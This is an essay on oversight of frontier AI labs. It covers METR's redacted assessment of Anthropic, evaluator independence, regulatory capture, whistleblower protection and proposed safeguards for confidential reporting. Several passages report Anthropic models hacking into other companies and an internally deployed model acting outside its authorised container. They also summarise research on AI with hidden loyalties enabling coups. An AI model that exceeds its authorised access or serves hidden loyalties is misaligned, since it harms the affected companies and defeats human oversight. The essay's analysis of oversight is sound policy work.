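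Trusting METR also isn't enough, because METR had to trust Anthropic. METR did not run the benchmarks on the unreleased models or choose all the records it saw. Fabrication is unlikely, because about fifteen interviews would have given staff many chances to contradict false records, but a selective answer to a request would be much harder to spot. Once Anthropic releases a model, anyone can test whether it fits the scores Anthropic gave for the same period, but models it never releases can't be checked this way.

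### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026, before the assessment appeared, SE Gyges argued that METR was not independent, citing staff friendships and Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority.

Money is the least worrying part of the relationship. METR relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. Anthropic gave it some for the November assessment, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

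Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding satisfies the financial part, but its operational independence is more doubtful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. METR could continue to exist without Anthropic, but it couldn't study the company's research from the inside.

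METR has said that this dependence affected its work on the Frontier Risk Report. Because it needs good relationships with companies, it let them leave silently and objected to redactions only when its case was fairly strong. It dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. METR's admissions support Gyges's argument about authority better than any friendship does, because a team of strangers would have faced the same pressure.

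METR's public record is the best evidence on the other side. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It agreed with the claim but wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only that report.

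That review also shows how limited the evaluator's role was six months earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate. By November, METR could tell readers what kind of evidence was missing and how much it mattered, but it still couldn't overrule a redaction.

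The November result is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a finding that its research had doubled in pace was unlikely to put investors off. But the finding surprised people at METR, which suggests that the evidence changed their minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's comments on the threshold and on the August wording are a better test of its independence, because Anthropic gained nothing from them.

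Anthropic defends the arrangement as a substitute for publishing everything. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions but did not endorse it.

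That defence is strong for redacting training measurements and the distribution of computing power, but weak for the difference in wording between the two August reports. Anthropic also didn't have to invite METR in, and a company that expects outsiders to publish whatever they see may not invite anyone. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report at all. Even trusted evaluators add some risk of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

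Anthropic could make the redacted evidence easier to trust without publishing it. It already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. One of them could examine the same records separately and publish its own estimate. METR's team was not unanimous and Anthropic's own researchers disagree, so a second group might well arrive at 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2. Comparing the two estimates would give readers some idea of how much the answer depends on the evidence and how much on who interprets it.

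## Who can hold the regulator to account if only the regulator is told?

METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment. If a developer reports a milestone only to a government office, people outside may not know the report exists. They can't ask whether officials read it, understood it or acted on it. California's confidential summaries already work much like this, because the state's public-records law doesn't cover them.

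### How can a sole regulator fail?

A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information and staff, and some hope to work for one later.

A related dispute arose in Britain in 2026 at ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, who had also advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to keep his public post. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the minister what would stop commercially valuable information from passing out of ARIA. Clifford had resigned by 7 September, according to the Business, Innovation, Science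 and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). ARIA regulates nobody, and neither committee alleged that he had passed anything on. But members of Parliament could object because the appointment was public, and they would have no such chance if a regulator made a biased decision about a milestone report they didn't know existed.

Offices can avoid such conflicts by not hiring from the industry, but they may then struggle to understand the information they receive. In April 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It changed its mind during his onboarding, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and reportedly chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Any government will face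 this choice, because most people who can judge a developer's safety case have worked for a developer. Officials who do understand a problem may still be slow to act, as the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank were.

A government may also want the capability for itself. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Transformer noted that the NSA was nonetheless reportedly using Mythos Preview, while CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend federal networks, reportedly had no access. The NSA protects systems as well as breaking into them, so its use of the model does not prove bad intent. But the same government was Anthropic's customer, its opponent in court and the recipient of its safety reports. An agency head whom the president can dismiss might find it hard to raise an alarm about a company the president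 favours, or to clear one the president dislikes.

### Would a president protect the whistleblower?

Kokotajlo thinks that secrecy could turn the president from a check on a developer into its protector. He set out the reasoning in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project:

1. A company that hides a very powerful AI from the White House takes a risk, because an employee might tell the president, who could shut the project down.
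2. Even leaders with bad intentions would therefore tell the president first. They would describe the technology as dangerous and ask for help in keeping it from China.
3. When an employee later came forward, the president's first thought would be that the employee was a traitor.
4. The White House could then help to suppress or discredit the employee, and probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

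This is a prediction about how presidents behave, and a president who distrusted the company might welcome the whistleblower. The second step is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on a conspiracy, since an honest company worried about spies would make the same request.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers a worse outcome: an illegal seizure of power using AI. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that protection. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to abilities such as hacking or weapons design.

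Government-only reporting doesn't cause any of these three, but it would make them harder for anyone else to notice. A model that doubles a company's research pace is far from one that can replace an army. The concern is that secrecy would already be a habit by the time a model could replace an army.

The usual reply is that elected governments are more accountable than companies, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs OpenAI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts.

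That is a good answer to who should decide, and a good reason for a company to tell the government about a milestone instead of keeping it to itself. It doesn't justify telling nobody else, because voters can only punish a decision they hear about. Elections are also slow compared with AI progress. At the late-2026 rate, the length of task that AI can complete would double more than six times in the two years between American congressional elections.

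### What must each check know first?

Between elections, other people and institutions can challenge an office that holds secret reports. Most of them need some information before they can start.

| Check | What it must already know | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | That a report or problem exists, and whom to ask | The company or agency, by refusing; the majority party, by not compelling an answer |
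| Inspector general | Which files or decisions deserve an audit | The president, by dismissal; some agency heads, on national-security grounds |
| Courts | Who was harmed, and by which decision | The government, by disputing the right to sue or claiming state secrets |
| Other governments | That the model exists | The developer, by withholding it; the home government, by classifying the findings |
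| Whistleblowers | The evidence, which they see at work | The employer, by dismissal; the government, by prosecution |

### Legislators and the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. He asked for either the unredacted report or the redacted material in some other form, along with the basis for each redaction, by 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

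Byrne also raised the redactions with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November, and posted the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham had just named transparency and independent verification among four principles for AI. He replied that he had spoken directly to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people at the labs thought governments needed to intervene. Byrne told him that the missing evidence was about how Anthropic uses AI "to keep AI safe", but METR had studied how much AI speeds up research. To avoid such mistakes, legislators need technical staff as well as documents.

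Anthropic answered on the day of the deadline. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that it could supply neither the unredacted report nor the missing information because the material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The letter did not explain the redactions individually.

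Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a company with a reason not to publish material can still show it to a committee.

He is right about that. Competitors would learn nothing from a sealed copy unless one of the committee's 11 members or their staff leaked it. Anthropic may fear that every other parliament would then ask for a copy, and each one would add some risk of a leak. The company could avoid most of that risk by letting members read the report in a supervised room.

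The committee would struggle to force disclosure. Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers, but they have little power over a company that keeps its papers in California. In 2018 MPs investigating Facebook obtained some of its internal documents because an American businessman who had them was visiting London.

If METR had not disclosed the redactions, Byrne could still have written to ask for the data behind its conclusions, as could anyone who had read them. His committee was already holding an inquiry into AI safety and had questioned Anthropic staff on 13 October. But he could not have asked why Anthropic made each cut, because he would not have known that a fuller version existed. Anthropic could have truthfully referred him to the published report. If METR had reported only to the American government, Byrne would have had no conclusions to ask about either.

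American legislators have had similar trouble. In August, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, asked Anthropic about incidents in which its models had hacked into other companies. The letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) relied on press reports and Anthropic's disclosure. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. He could ask good questions because Anthropic had disclosed the incidents, but he couldn't make it answer. A House committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only if its majority wants one.

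Briefing a few legislators in confidence doesn't solve the problem, because they may not be able to use what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but the programme was classified, so he couldn't correct the answer in public.

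### Can an inspector general see inside?

Most large American agencies have an inspector general, who audits the agency from within and also reports to Congress. An inspector general can investigate without waiting for a leak, because the law gives the office a right to see the agency's files. That access makes it the official check best placed to oversee a confidential reporting system.

But the president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In defence and some other sensitive areas, the department head can also stop an investigation on national-security grounds, though Congress must be told.

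A 2019 case shows both the strength and the weakness of the office. An intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. The law required the acting director of national intelligence to pass it to Congress within seven days, but he held it back after consulting the Justice Department. Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee issued a subpoena, the press uncovered much of the story, and the administration released the complaint about six weeks after the officer filed it.

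Trump reacted much as Kokotajlo would expect. He compared the people who had informed the whistleblower to spies, and he fired Atkinson the following April. But he did not keep the complaint secret. Atkinson's brief notice gave Congress something specific to demand, just as METR's statement about redactions did for Byrne.

### Why did one surveillance case fail and another succeed?

Courts can overrule a regulator, but only if someone brings a case. In the federal courts, that person must show a concrete injury, which is difficult if the government keeps the cause secret.

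In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They often spoke to people the government was likely to watch. The Supreme Court rejected the case five to four without deciding whether the surveillance was legal, because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their own conversations or was certainly about to.

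The government had assured the justices that it would notify criminal defendants if it used such evidence against them, so somebody would be able to sue. The justices relied on that assurance, but prosecutors had not been giving the notice, and the plaintiffs had no way to know. The Justice Department had to change its practice later that year.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, leaked a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. This was a different programme from the one in the earlier case. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the government was collecting its records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court held that Congress had not authorised the bulk collection. The following month, Congress passed a law ending it.

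Judges had been reviewing the phone-records programme since 2006 in a secret court that heard only from the government, and they had repeatedly approved it. The appeals court heard both sides and interpreted the same law differently. A confidential reader may therefore add little if it hears only the regulator's account.

A citizen who wanted to challenge an AI regulator would have a harder time than the ACLU. The complaint would probably be that the regulator received a warning and did nothing, and American courts seldom overrule an agency's decision not to act. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue the developer instead. Their lawyers could ask for the company's earlier reports to the government, but only if they had reason to think such reports existed.

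### Could another government check?

Foreign governments have a stake in American AI and don't answer to the president. Britain's AI Security Institute also has the technical staff to test frontier models. But *Guardrails for growth* points out that the institute is not a regulator. It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will get access to a model before release or that anything will be done when it and the company disagree about safety.

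Companies have shown how easily they can withdraw that cooperation. In early September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Those disputes were about models due for release. A company could refuse even more quietly to share a model it used only in-house, because officials in London might not know about it.

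Diplomacy tends to be discreet as well. In *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a written exchange, an MP asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause its next model and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. The minister replied on 3 December that Britain engages regularly with the United States on AI, but did not say whether the two governments had discussed either matter.

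A government can be more open when it chooses. The institute warned Burnham in a letter on 29 November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The next day he read from the letter to MPs and promised to publish it. The warning was useful even without any company's data, but releasing it was Burnham's decision, and the letter would have stayed private if he had disagreed with it.

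### What happened to three researchers at OpenAI?

Employees can start without a lead, because they see the evidence at work. They also have the most to lose.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) report two conflicting accounts of the dismissals.

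OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They also feared that the company would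 use the dismissals to end METR's work or restrict its access.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its records. Companies sometimes have to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but staff who work with evaluators handle sensitive information every day, so an unexplained dismissal for mishandling it will make them more cautious, whichever account is true. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers. They could do so because the three had spoken publicly.

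### What does whistleblower law protect?

SB 53 may not help someone in Korbak's position, because it protects staff who go to officials but not those who talk to an evaluator such as METR. It also protects reports to someone inside the company with power over the problem, so concerns that the three raised with managers might be covered. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

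SB 53 is less help to an employee who wants to report a milestone. Doubling the pace of AI research breaks no law, so the employee would have to identify a specific and substantial danger, which might be difficult. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research institute, had noted that seriously risky conduct may be legal and suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure concerns a substantial and specific danger. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends not limiting the kinds of risk covered and also protecting staff at evaluation organisations. Its broader wording would suit milestones better, since an employee wouldn't have to predict how faster research might hurt someone.

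Congress could give whistleblowers a way to report that bypasses the executive branch. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees as well as contractors, according to AIWI. It would also let them report to any member of Congress. If the president and the company shared a secret, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, an employee could tell a member of the opposition party.

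That route might close if the government classified the information. A member of Congress has no automatic right to receive classified material from a company's employee, and anyone who gives it to a reporter risks prosecution. The Justice Department charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. The ACLU won its case because he broke the law, and oversight shouldn't depend on someone being willing to do that.

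### Four safeguards for a confidential system

A government could keep the contents of developers' reports secret and still let other people notice when the regulator fails.

**A public list of reports.** The office would publish the developer's name, the date and the type of each report it receives, and later whether it had finished its review. Byrne could then have asked about a named document, and a litigant's lawyers would know what to request. Without the list, the office could say that it can neither confirm nor deny having any reports, as the CIA has done with records requests. If developers reported only when something alarming happened, the list would give rivals a hint. Routine quarterly reports would hide that signal, and the office could wait a few weeks before listing an urgent report. Developers should publish their own lists too, so that anyone could spot a report that appeared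 on only one of them.

Yearly statistics are useful only if the office counts the right things. Before Snowden's leak, the Justice Department told Congress each year how many orders for business records the secret court had granted, and the figure for 2012 was 212. No reader could have guessed that a few of those orders covered the phone calls of millions of people. A statement from an AI office that it had received 40 reports would be equally uninformative. The office should publish how many reports described a crossed threshold, how many it disputed, how long it took to respond, and how often it asked a developer to change something. Some of these totals would point to a particular company, but most are worth publishing anyway.

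American classified records generally stay secret for up to 25 years before automatic declassification, which is too long for a technology that changes within months. A developer's report to the office could become public after a year unless someone justified keeping it secret. If the length of tasks that models can handle kept growing at its late-2026 rate, it would be about ten times greater by then, so most of the report's test results would be of little use to a rival. The public could still see what the office knew and when. Some passages would need to stay secret longer, such as a description of an attack on encryption that banks still use. The office shouldn't decide those extensions alone, because it would have a reason to keep its own mistakes secret.

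A second reader, whom neither the president nor the agency controls, should see the full reports. In the United States this could be a technical team at GAO, which works for Congress. The auditors whom companies must hire under the White House Accord would be a poor substitute, because the companies choose and pay them. After the phone-records scandal, Congress let the secret surveillance court call on independent experts to argue against the government in important cases. The second reader could likewise hear from a specialist whose job was to attack the developer's safety case.

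Reading the reports isn't enough if the government can stop the reader from speaking. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, but it needs the prime minister's clearance to publish its findings. It sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but he did not clear it before the December election, and it came out in July 2020. The reader therefore needs the right to say publicly, without anyone's permission, that it disagrees with the regulator or that something important is missing, even if it can't say what. METR kept a similar right in its agreement with Anthropic.
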